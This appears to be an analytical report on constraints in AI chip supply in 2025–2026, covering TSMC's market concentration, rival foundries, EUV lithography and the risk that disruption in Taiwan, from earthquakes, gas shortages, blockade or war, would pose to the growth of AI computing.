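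In late 2024, the four companies used nearly all the CoWoS capacity, but other buyers bought more than a third of the HBM. Some of those buyers were Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls took effect. During 2025, TSMC expanded packaging quickly, Nvidia's HBM purchases almost tripled, and memory became the tighter limit.

The quarterly figures are uncertain, particularly for CoWoS in early 2025 and HBM at the end of that year, where small changes in timing assumptions push estimated use above supply. The 84% share of CoWoS capacity leaves out companies that Epoch AI does not track, so the other 16% was not necessarily idle. TrendForce considers CoWoS to have been in short supply continuously since 2023, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026). Packaging probably became less scarce in 2025 but was still not plentiful.

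Logic wafers limited output less in those years because the four designers used only a small share of leading-edge wafers and could get more by outbidding phone and PC companies. That became much harder in 2026, once AI chips were using most N3 capacity.

### Did N3 or memory limit output in 2026?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues ranked N3 wafers first among the limits on accelerator output, followed by memory, and described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. In May, Epoch AI wrote that the memory bottleneck was likely to last through 2027 and that advanced logic would become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

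Epoch AI's analysis and the forecast by Chiam and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years. Epoch AI's data measure what four companies consumed up to the end of 2025, when few accelerators used N3. Its expectation for 2027 does not come from those data. Chiam and colleagues forecast customer demand for N3 wafers in 2026 and 2027 and compared it with TSMC's capacity. Their method is more relevant to the period after the move to N3, though outsiders cannot check the model behind it.

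Using more wafers for accelerators also increases demand for memory and packaging. In the article's scenario, phone makers give up 109,000 N3 wafers, enough for 1.5 to 2.7 million Rubin GPUs at 14 to 25 per wafer. These GPUs would raise the industry's 2026 HBM demand by 10–18% and, at 12 packages per CoWoS wafer, take up one to almost two months of TSMC's packaging capacity. Even at the article's own much lower figure of 0.7 million GPUs, HBM demand would rise by about 5%. If memory and packaging are already at capacity, most of the freed wafers would not increase accelerator output.

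Their judgment that the packaging shortage was easing turned out to be wrong. Wei said in July that packaging was limiting customers' growth, which is strong evidence because the statement is unflattering to TSMC. In September, Chen reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply, and the November reports still describe CoWoS lines as full.

One explanation is that TSMC planned its packaging capacity around the N3 output it expected. Chiam and colleagues point out that extra CoWoS lines would be useless without wafers to supply them. TSMC then got more N3 wafers out of its existing fabs. Packages also grew larger, and server CPUs began to take up capacity on the same lines.

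Supplies of N3 wafers, HBM and packaging all appear to be close to their limits in late 2026, and which one runs out first probably differs between companies. A designer with plenty of HBM under contract may be short of N3 wafers, while another may have dies but no packaging slots. No public figures are precise enough to rank the three by scarcity across the industry.

The packaging shortage should ease first, because new tools take months rather than years to arrive and because ASE, Amkor and Intel can take some of the work. TrendForce still expects packaging to stay tight through 2027, partly because substrates, raw materials and packaging equipment have become scarce too. Memory makers can move some wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM if customers pay enough, but, like TSMC, they lack the cleanroom space for a large expansion. N3 is likely to be the hardest limit in 2027, because AI chips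 will already be using most of the N3 wafers they could take from other products and the new fabs will have only begun to ramp.

### Power and data centers

A shortage of electricity limits how many accelerators their owners can switch on, but does not directly reduce how many factories make. At about 1,000 watts each, the 26 million accelerators in DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 would draw about 26 gigawatts, roughly the output of 26 large nuclear reactors, not counting the power for other processors, network equipment and cooling.

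In March, Chiam and colleagues still listed data centers and power among the major constraints, but wrote that silicon had become the industry's scarcest input. According to 张, TSMC said in October that its inspections of American data centers had gone well and that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC wants investors to believe this, but it also has good reason to check carefully. Its statement covers only the United States and gives little information about individual sites, where a late grid connection can leave a finished building without power.

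Rising GPU rental prices don't show whether data centers are short of chips or electricity, because either shortage would raise them. A growing stock of finished accelerators would be a clearer sign that power had become the limit. In January 2026, Nvidia held finished products that had cost it $8.8 billion to make. Epoch AI attributes $2.45 billion of this to H200s that Nvidia probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval, and assumes that most of the rest sold within about a quarter.

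## Why one company makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips

TSMC can ration N3 wafers because its customers have almost no other suppliers. It earns a little under three quarters of all foundry revenue and around nine tenths of the revenue from 5-nanometer and newer processes, and it makes nearly all AI accelerators.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), which calculates the index for each step of the AI supply chain.

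The table shows the index calculation for all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, using shares from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

| Foundry | Share of revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 72.5% | 5,256 |
| Samsung | 5.9% | 35 |
| SMIC (China) | 5.4% | 29 |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 3.9% | 15 |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | 3.2% | 10 |
| Next five, 0.8–2.3% each | 5.5% | 8 |
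| Index | | About 5,350 |

The result, 5,350, is equivalent to a market of 1.9 equal firms (10,000 / 5,350), and TSMC's share alone accounts for 98% of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC a similar 73%, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024. Samsung's share fell from 10% to about 7% over the same period.

These totals include simple chips made on decades-old processes, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. TSMC reported that 66% of its second-quarter wafer revenue, or about $22.4 billion, came from 5-nanometer and newer processes. Samsung's foundry revenue from all processes was $3.26 billion. If all of that had come from the leading edge, TSMC would still have had 87% of the two companies' combined leading-edge revenue. If half of it did, TSMC's share was 93%. These shares put the index for this narrower market between 7,800 and 8,700.

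TSMC makes "nearly all" AI accelerators, according to Epoch AI, but there is no percentage for its share. The main exceptions are Huawei's Ascend chips, which SMIC makes in China, and some specialized chips made by Samsung. Even Intel, which has its own fabs, had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator.

Two neighboring steps, advanced packaging and leading-edge lithography, are about as concentrated. Akimitsu scores packaging at 8,100, which is just the square of TSMC's share of about 90%, and lithography at 10,000, the maximum. High-bandwidth memory, which has three suppliers, scores 4,174, and cloud computing scores only 1,410.

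A high score does not prove that a company is exploiting its position. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that a firm can gain share by being better, and that the score depends on how the market is defined. The evidence on TSMC is mixed. Its operating margin of 60.3% in the second quarter suggests a lot of market power, but it charges much less for N3 wafers than AI companies would be willing to pay.

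### The 92% figure

Taiwan had 92% of the world's factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%, according to a 2021 study by BCG and SIA. Articles often cite the 92% as Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips. The figure does not measure TSMC's market share, chips sold or AI accelerators.

The cutoff also relied on node names. Intel's 10-nanometer process was roughly comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, but the below-10-nanometer category excluded Intel's, so the United States had a share of zero.

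*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (SIA and BCG, 2024) gives new figures for 2022, with Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31%. South Korea's figure is hard to reconcile with Samsung's small share of revenue. Some of the difference may come from chips Samsung makes for its own phones, which TrendForce leaves out, and some from cheaper or idle capacity.

A more current estimate of Taiwan's share of leading-edge production can be based on TSMC's share of leading-edge foundry revenue, which is 87–93%. TSMC makes almost all of those chips in Taiwan. It designed its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers per month, about 5% of its current output at 5 nanometers and below. Excluding that capacity, Taiwan's share would be 83–89%. The share would be lower if it counted the processors Intel makes for itself, which do not appear in foundry revenue.

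### Fabs have to be full

BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that an advanced logic fab costs up to $20 billion. If a company spreads $20 billion over five years and the fab can make 30,000 wafers per month, each wafer has to recover about $11,000 of the investment when the fab is full and $22,000 when it is half full. That $22,000 is more than TSMC charges for an N3 wafer, even before counting staff, materials and electricity. A new foundry therefore needs large orders from the start, but customers are reluctant to place them with a foundry that has no track record.

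Smaller companies gave up for this reason. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometer process, and UMC had already decided not to go beyond 14 nanometers. TSMC's 2026 investment budget of $60–64 billion is almost five times what Samsung's foundry would earn in a year at its second-quarter pace.

Cost explains why there are so few competitors, but not why Samsung and Intel are so far behind. Both companies could afford to build leading-edge fabs, and both built them. Samsung makes very large profits from memory, and Intel spent heavily on new fabs in the early 2020s.

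### Yield matters more for AI chips

A foundry finds and removes defects by making wafers, so the foundry with the most orders tends to learn fastest. In the best-known measurement of this effect, a 1994 study of memory chips titled *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow found that each doubling of a company's cumulative output lowered its cost per chip by about 20%. At that rate, a company that had made eight times as many chips as a rival, or three doublings, would have about half the cost per chip (0.8³ = 0.51). Companies learned about three times as much from making a chip themselves as from a competitor making one.

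The same study found that little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips. If that is also true of logic, each new node should give competitors a new chance to catch up, and TSMC's lead cannot come from volume alone. Its development work matters too. In July, TSMC reported a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory test chip for A14, a process that will not enter volume production until 2028. Such test chips are much easier to make than accelerators, but few companies are willing to publish results like these two years before production.

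Differences in yield between foundries are very expensive for accelerators because the dies are so large. Suppose a rival foundry gets a yield of 60% on a phone chip of 1 square centimeter. Under the simple yield model, its process has 0.51 defects per square centimeter. The yield on an accelerator die of 8 square centimeters would then be 1.7%. If the designer can switch off faulty units in 70% of the die, the yield rises to about 29%. A mature process with 0.1 defects per square centimeter would reach 79% on the same design.

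With two dies per package, the rival's wafer would yield 8 or 9 accelerators and the mature wafer about 23. To match the cost per accelerator of a $20,000 TSMC wafer, the rival could charge only about $7,500 per wafer. That is less than the construction cost of the fab, which comes to $11,000 per wafer even when the fab runs at full capacity. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips while its owner loses money on AI chips.

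This also makes press reports of a rival's yield hard to interpret, because they rarely include the die size. A 60% yield is excellent for a large accelerator but poor for a small phone chip.

### Designs, trust and packaging

Changing foundries is slow because a chip design is tied to one foundry's rules. On the July call, Wei said that choosing a new process, trying it on test chips, preparing capacity and ramping up production takes about five years.

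Past cases show that switching foundries can take less than five years. Apple used both Samsung and TSMC for the same iPhone processor in 2015. Nvidia made its 2020 gaming GPUs at Samsung and its 2020 data center GPUs at TSMC, then returned to TSMC for the next generation of gaming GPUs in 2022. Qualcomm moved its best phone chip from Samsung to TSMC within a single product generation in 2022. But these companies already knew both foundries, and the processes they used were already running. The five-year estimate seems more realistic for a customer that has to wait for a new process or a new fab.

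Wei names technology, manufacturing and customer trust as the three foundations of the business. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so it has none to favor when capacity is short and no reason to copy a customer's design. Samsung, by contrast, makes phones and phone processors, and Intel makes processors that compete with those of AMD and Nvidia.

The evidence that trust has decided orders is weaker than the evidence that yield has. Apple bought its processors from Samsung for years while the two companies fought over phones, and it left when TSMC's technology was improving quickly. Nvidia still depends on Samsung for memory. Trust probably matters most when two foundries are otherwise closely matched.

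Customers had a strong reason to stay with TSMC while its CoWoS packaging was the only proven way to build large accelerators. Intel and Amkor can now package TSMC's dies, so packaging explains TSMC's position less well in late 2026 than it did in 2023. TSMC still has an advantage in packaging the largest accelerators. According to 张, Wei said in October that he believed no other company was mass-producing packages five times as large as the printable area.

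Yield on large dies is the best supported of these causes. It explains why Samsung could win some phone and memory-related work but very few accelerators, and why money was not enough.

### Why high profits have not brought quick entry

An operating margin of 60% would normally attract competitors. But a company that decided in late 2026 to build a fab wouldn't reach full output until sometime between 2029 and 2031, even if it already had a working process. TSMC's four additional N3 fabs should all be open by then, so the shortage that prompted the investment may be over.

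TSMC also keeps its prices moderate and rations wafers instead, which discourages less efficient competitors from entering, whether or not TSMC intends this. In the example above, the rival could charge only $7,500 per wafer because TSMC charges $20,000. If TSMC charged 2.3 times as much, enough to earn a memory maker's margin, the rival could charge about $17,000 and recover its investment.

A new foundry cannot win many accelerator orders with a discount either. At 14 to 25 Rubin GPUs per wafer, Nvidia pays $800 to $1,430 per GPU for the N3 wafer. A foundry that charged 30% less would save Nvidia $240 to $430 on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Akimitsu makes the same point about the whole supply chain, where the earliest inputs are such a small part of the final cost that losing one is a much greater danger than paying more for it.

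A shortage is a rival foundry's best opportunity. If Nvidia could sell more GPUs than it can make, a $20,000 wafer that yields only 8 of them would be worth buying despite the high cost per chip. Nvidia would still need time to adapt its design to the foundry's process, and enough memory and packaging for the additional GPUs, both of which are also scarce.

### What Samsung makes

Samsung followed its early 3-nanometer process with a 2-nanometer process called SF2. The first major product made on SF2 was the Exynos 2600, a processor for Samsung's own phones. Counterpoint Research describes improving SF2's yield as the foundry's main goal in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung does not publish the yield.

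Most of the recent demand for Samsung's foundry is for its older 4- and 5-nanometer processes. TrendForce reports that new orders, including those for HBM base dies, were gradually ramping up, and that Samsung had raised its prices for 5-nanometer and newer processes. But its foundry revenue grew only 1.8% from the first quarter to the second. Because prices rose, Samsung may not have sold more wafers.

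Samsung's most important contract is with Tesla. In July 2025, Samsung announced a $16.5 billion order that runs until the end of 2033, and Elon Musk said that Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, would make Tesla's AI6 chip. The order averages about $2 billion a year, which is 15% of Samsung's current foundry revenue but only about 1% of TSMC's. Samsung postponed the Taylor fab's opening from 2024 to 2026, partly because it lacked customers. If the fab started on the revised date, it would still be early in its production ramp.

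Samsung also makes chips for Nvidia. Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that Samsung was making the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for running trained AI models quickly. It keeps its data in SRAM on the die and needs no HBM, so it avoids the shortages of both memory and TSMC capacity. But it works alongside Nvidia's main GPUs, which TSMC still makes, and cannot replace them.

Samsung is therefore the only foundry besides TSMC and those in China with substantial leading-edge volume and external customers for AI chips. It does not mass-produce a large accelerator like Rubin or a TPU.

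### Intel's 18A and 14A

Intel's newest process in production, 18A, uses gate-all-around transistors and delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. Intel began making laptop processors with it in Arizona in 2025 and planned to add server processors in 2026. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, said in October 2025 that yields were good enough to supply these products but too low for normal profit margins.

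Nearly all of Intel's foundry revenue comes from its own product divisions, so the volume of 18A wafers is weak evidence of whether other companies trust the process. TrendForce's ranking of the ten largest foundries does not include Intel. Intel has also been a customer of TSMC, which made the main dies of some of Intel's recent PC processors on N3B.

Intel has designed its next process, 14A, with outside customers in mind. In July 2025, it warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A if it could not find a significant customer. A month later, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Nvidia then agreed to invest $5 billion. The deals made Intel more likely to survive, but neither included an order to manufacture Nvidia's GPUs.

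In April 2026, Wei publicly called Intel a formidable competitor, according to Mujtaba's *TSMC's CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor*, which also mentions Intel's alliance with Tesla on the Terafab project. SemiWiki quotes Wei as adding that Intel and Tesla were "still our customers". By the end of 2026, Intel's most useful contribution to accelerator supply was probably its packaging.

### Rapidus and Terafab

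Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has large government subsidies and 2-nanometer technology developed with IBM. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and showed its first working transistors that summer. It plans volume production for 2027, so it has no commercial output in 2026. It wants to make smaller batches of chips quickly, which could suit companies that get little attention from TSMC, but it has never brought a fab to volume production.

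Musk's Terafab, a very large chip factory in Texas meant to supply his own companies, is still only a plan. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC publicly acknowledged talks about the project for the first time in October 2026. TSMC's Wei left the form of cooperation open, except that TSMC must run the fab, a condition that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* also emphasizes.

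The talks suggest that a rich customer cannot simply build its own leading-edge fab. Musk's companies had already allied with Intel on the project and given Samsung a large contract, yet they were still negotiating with TSMC. But a buyer that wanted better terms would also talk to several foundries. TSMC's statements do not commit either side.

### ASML supplies every competitor

With its monopoly on EUV machines, ASML has an even stronger position in its market than TSMC has. The smallest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows approximately from:

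smallest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can collect, and k depends on the process. Setting k at 0.3 gives a rough comparison.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, lens in water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 86 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 25 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 15 nm |

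Samsung and Intel buy the same ASML machines as TSMC, so ASML's monopoly cannot explain TSMC's lead. Intel installed the first High-NA machine in 2024. Wei said in October that TSMC would begin using High-NA machines in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough, and he denied that waiting put TSMC at a disadvantage.

However, ASML limits how quickly the whole industry can expand. An N3E fab that makes 30,000 wafers per month needs 19 EUV exposures per wafer, or 570,000 a month. If a machine averages 100 wafers an hour around the clock, the fab needs about eight machines. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, enough for five or six such fabs if the memory makers had bought none.

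The Morgan Stanley analyst who brought up ASML's 2028 expansion in July also asked Wei whether competitors might take more of it. Wei talked about how hard it is to switch foundries and did not address the machines. TSMC's large, predictable orders probably help it get machines early, but any foundry that can pay and plan ahead can get some.

### Chinese fabs without EUV

Export controls prevent Chinese foundries from buying EUV machines, so SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips with deep ultraviolet machines. These machines need two or more passes to pattern each dense layer, and each additional pass can be slightly misaligned with the one before. If a wafer needs 20 extra passes and each leaves 99% of the dies undamaged, the extra passes alone reduce the yield to 82% (0.99^20).

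TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone in late 2025 and found a processor made on a newer SMIC process, called N+3. TechInsights judged N+3 more advanced than SMIC's 7-nanometer process but clearly less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated about 800,000. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend family.

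Estimates of Huawei's chip supply differ partly because Huawei did not depend on SMIC alone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Each 910C contains two dies, so the stockpile would have been enough for up to a million 910Cs before packaging losses. An estimate of what Huawei can sell will therefore be much higher than an estimate of what SMIC can make. Officials who defend export controls also have a reason to prefer low numbers.

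The yield is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that Huawei's yield on its newest AI chips had risen to nearly 40% from 20% a year before. This is a single report, and it is almost two years old.

Still, these figures give a rough idea of scale. If an Ascend die measures 650 square millimeters, about 79 fit on a wafer. Making 1.6 million good dies a year would then take about 4,200 wafers per month at a 40% yield, or about 8,400 at 20%. TSMC makes 190,000–200,000 N3 wafers per month. SMIC must also make Huawei's phone chips on its advanced lines, and Huawei is short of HBM, so additional logic wafers might not become finished accelerators.

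China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### Will the shortage spread orders to other foundries?

Several analysts expect other foundries to benefit from TSMC's shortage. TrendForce described "order spillover effects" across the industry in its report on the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research expected orders to move to other foundries as TSMC adjusted its capacity. It also expected the major foundries to produce more wafers and run their advanced lines closer to full capacity during the year.

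The table compares this claim with TrendForce's revenue data. The 2025 figures come from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

| Foundry revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $33.1 billion | $33.7 billion | $40.2 billion | 22% |
| Samsung | $3.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 2% |
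| SMIC | $2.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion | About 26% |

Samsung gained a little ground at the end of 2025 and then lost it. TSMC's revenue rose by $7.1 billion over the three quarters, and Samsung's by less than $0.1 billion. Orders did move to SMIC, and Counterpoint Research attributes this to strong Chinese demand and overflow from abroad. But TrendForce links SMIC's growth to PCs, memory, networking products and the supporting chips in AI servers. So far, the orders that moved have mostly been for older processes, where changing foundries is easier.

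Wei answers questions about competition by saying there is "no shortcut". He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, but Samsung's slow progress since 2022, Intel's search for customers, and the revenue data all support his claim.

The revenue data cannot answer the question, because a foundry is paid years after a customer chooses it. An accelerator designer that turned to Samsung at the start of 2026 would get its first chips in mid-2027 at the earliest. If Wei's five-year estimate is right, orders that customers began exploring in 2025 would reach high volume around 2030. He expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, so the shortage might last long enough for some of these efforts to succeed.

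TSMC also seems to take the risk seriously. Wei said in July that the company considers the competition whenever it plans capacity. In October he told investors that TSMC did not want to leave business to others, and announced the additional N3 fab in Tainan. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply chain sources thought TSMC was also becoming more open about its bargaining power. This is consistent with its concern about competition, since TSMC's power over its customers gives them more reason to pay for an alternative.

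Over the next two years, Samsung and Intel will most likely win more specialized AI chips, supporting dies and packaging, while the largest accelerators stay at TSMC. Volume production of a large Nvidia, Google or Amazon accelerator at Samsung or Intel would be strong evidence of a shift away from TSMC. Terafab would be weaker evidence even if it opened on time, because under TSMC's condition it would add capacity without adding a competitor.

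## Dependence on Taiwan, and what fabs abroad can change

TSMC is the only foundry that mass-produces the largest accelerators, and it makes almost all of its leading-edge wafers in Taiwan. An event that stopped its Taiwanese fabs would therefore stop most of the world's supply of AI chips. The length of the interruption would depend on the cause.

| Hazard | What it damages | Likely interruption |
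|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Wafers in process, sometimes tools | Days to a few months |
| Shortage of gas or materials | Power supply or individual production steps | Weeks to months |
| Blockade | Fuel imports, supplies and chip exports | As long as the blockade, plus a restart |
| War | Fabs, power grid and staff | Years |

### Earthquakes

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck near the east coast on April 3, 2024. TSMC reported that more than 70% of its tools were running again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. Its EUV machines were undamaged. The company scrapped some unfinished wafers and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion ($90 million) after insurance.

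A weaker, magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025, cost TSMC more because it struck closer to Tainan, the center of N3 production. TSMC lost about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance from the earthquake and its aftershocks. It did not publish the number of scrapped wafers, and press reports ranged from 10,000 to more than 30,000. If 30,000 were scrapped, the loss would be about $5,300 per wafer, which is plausible for advanced wafers partway through production. TSMC shipped about 3.3 million wafers that quarter, so even 30,000 would be less than 1% of its output.

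An earthquake of the same strength could destroy more N3 wafers today because the fabs hold more of them. At 190,000–200,000 wafers per month, with each wafer taking 14 to 20 weeks to make, 610,000 to 920,000 N3 wafers are in process at any time. If an earthquake destroyed a tenth of them, TSMC would lose 10 to 14 days of N3 output, even with every tool intact.

Both earthquakes were mild tests for the Tainan fabs. In April 2016, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck almost directly beneath Sony's image sensor fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and Sony needed about three and a half months to return it to full production. A similar earthquake beneath Tainan could shut down most of the world's N3 capacity for months, especially if it damaged EUV machines, which ASML cannot replace quickly.

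### Gas, power and helium

Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas and imports almost all of that gas by ship. The law requires importers to store only about 11 days' supply. Qatar has been one of Taiwan's main suppliers, and its tankers have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar also produces about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks.

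The 2026 crisis in the Middle East threatened TSMC's supplies of power and materials. In April, TSMC told investors that it bought helium and hydrogen from several suppliers in different regions and held safety stocks. It also said the Taiwanese government had assured it that the island had enough liquefied gas to last until at least May. The company expected no near-term disruption, but warned that some chemicals and gases would probably become more expensive.

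No interruption is visible in TSMC's later results. Revenue grew 12% in the second quarter and 16% in the third. Gross margin rose 1.5 percentage points in the second quarter, so any increase in the cost of gases was small compared with TSMC's other savings. TSMC did not mention gas or helium in its prepared remarks in July, or in the October remarks that 张 transcribed.

This is good evidence that TSMC can cope with losing one supplying region, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with a blockade. The April assurance covered at least six weeks and storage would last only 11 days, so the assurance must have relied on cargoes still to arrive.

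### Blockade and war

China could halt Taiwan's chip production by keeping fuel ships away. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) describes 26 war games of a blockade, run for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It estimates that Taiwan's natural gas would run out in about 10 days, its coal in 7 weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. The government would have to ration electricity, and large fabs would be an obvious place to cut, since TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's power. TSMC's fabs also need a steady supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and service engineers.

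Estimates of the economic damage vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Bloomberg's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Welch, Leonard and colleagues, 2024) modeled the first year of both a war and a blockade. The Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (Vest, Kratz and Goujon, 2022) added up the business that a blockade would put at risk. In 2023, Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, gave the Senate an estimate for a halt at TSMC alone. In 2021, BCG and SIA considered a year without Taiwanese logic chips.

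| Estimate | Scenario | Cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch and colleagues | War involving the US | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output | Lost chips, broken trade with China, financial shock |
| Welch and colleagues | Blockade | About 5% of world output | The same channels, with smaller shocks |
| Vest and colleagues | Blockade | Over $2 trillion a year | Trade and revenue at risk, before sanctions or escalation |
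| Haines | Halt at TSMC | $600 billion to $1 trillion a year | Effect on the world economy in the first several years |
| BCG and SIA | One year without Taiwanese logic chips | $490 billion | Lost revenue of electronics makers |

Vest and colleagues estimate that companies that need Taiwanese chips have up to $1.6 trillion in revenue at risk. A carmaker that cannot finish a $40,000 car for lack of a $5 chip loses $40,000 in revenue, but society loses less because the steel and labor can go to other uses. Revenue at risk therefore overstates the loss of output.

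All of these estimates also predate most of the AI boom and mainly cover phones, cars and computers. A halt now would also leave idle the data centers that companies have built for chips not yet made. Haines's range is probably the most relevant to TSMC, but it is likely too low for 2026.

A war would also disrupt chip supply for longer than the one year covered by the models. BCG and SIA estimated that replacing Taiwan's capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years seems optimistic, since TSMC says a fab takes three to five years to go from groundbreaking to full output, particularly if TSMC's Taiwanese engineers could not help.

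### The silicon shield

Some people argue that Taiwan's chips make a Chinese attack less likely, because China would hurt its own electronics industry by attacking and the United States would have a strong reason to defend its chip supply. The journalist Craig Addison popularized this idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*.

China could not expect to capture working fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invades. If Liu is right, this threat seems unnecessary, and carrying it out would require the Taiwanese to ruin their own economy while fighting to defend it.

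The case against the shield is that governments do not decide on war by adding up trade losses. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although Europe was its largest gas customer. Welch and colleagues estimated that a war would cost China almost 17% of its output in the first year, mostly from disrupted trade and sanctions rather than a shortage of chips. If those losses did not deter China, losing TSMC probably would not either. US export controls have also reduced what China has to lose, since it can no longer buy the best accelerators TSMC makes.

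The American half of the argument seems stronger. The United States depends on these chips more than it did in 2001, partly because of AI. Critics in Taiwan worry that fabs in Arizona will weaken the US commitment. Whether they do will depend on how much production moves, and the 2028 estimate below suggests a small part.

### What a halt would do to AI computing

Fast growth makes the stock of AI chips very young. If the total grows by a factor of g each year, the share added in the last twelve months is 1 − 1/g.

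| Growth per year | Basis | Share added in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | Trend from 2022 to late 2025 | 70% |
| 2.7–4.1× | 90% range for that trend | 63–76% |
| 2.6× | The year to November 2026 | 62% |
| 2.5× | Trend in quarterly sales since 2024 | 60% |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*, which fits a trend to quarterly sales of computing power. The newer figure of 2.6 is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also finds that growth in these sales has slowed from roughly 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since. The often quoted share of 70% is therefore somewhat out of date, and about 62% is more accurate for late 2026.

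The total passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. If the total grew 2.6×, it would reach about 39 million by the end of 2026.

These chips would keep running if production in Taiwan halted. Services such as chatbots and coding agents would continue, and the stock of accelerators would grow for a while as those already on their way arrived. The next table assumes that, without the halt, sales would have stayed on the 2.6× trend.

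| What stops | Sales that continue | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| New wafer starts only | 24–30 weeks | 55–74% |
| All fabrication, while packaging continues | About 10 weeks | 20% |
| Fabrication and packaging | About 2 weeks (a guess) | 4% |

A severe earthquake in Tainan might resemble the middle row, since TSMC also packages chips in other parts of Taiwan. A blockade or war would resemble the last row. Computing power in use would keep rising for slightly longer than sales, because Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, and some of them have not yet been installed in a data center.

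If today's stock of computing power is 100, it would grow to 260 in a year and 676 in two on the current trend. With a halt, it would stay at 104 to 120. The world would have 40–46% of the computing power it would have had without the halt after one year, and 15–18% after two.

A short halt in production can cause a much longer gap in sales. If TSMC stopped for 13 weeks and lost its wafers in process, new wafers would take another 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so the gap for buyers would be 27 to 33 weeks. If the wafers in process were still usable, the gap would be only 13 weeks.

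### How long the existing chips would last

Epoch AI ignores worn-out chips because growth makes them negligible. During a long halt they would matter. The best public data come from Meta, whose paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the failures in a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty HBM another 72. If each of these had destroyed a GPU, the annual loss would be about 9%:

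220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 0.09

Technicians can repair or reset many faulty GPUs, so the rate of permanent failure is probably well below 9% a year. At 9%, 75% of the stock would still work after three years, and at 3%, 91% would. Companies usually retire accelerators because newer ones are more efficient, but in a halt there would be no newer ones.

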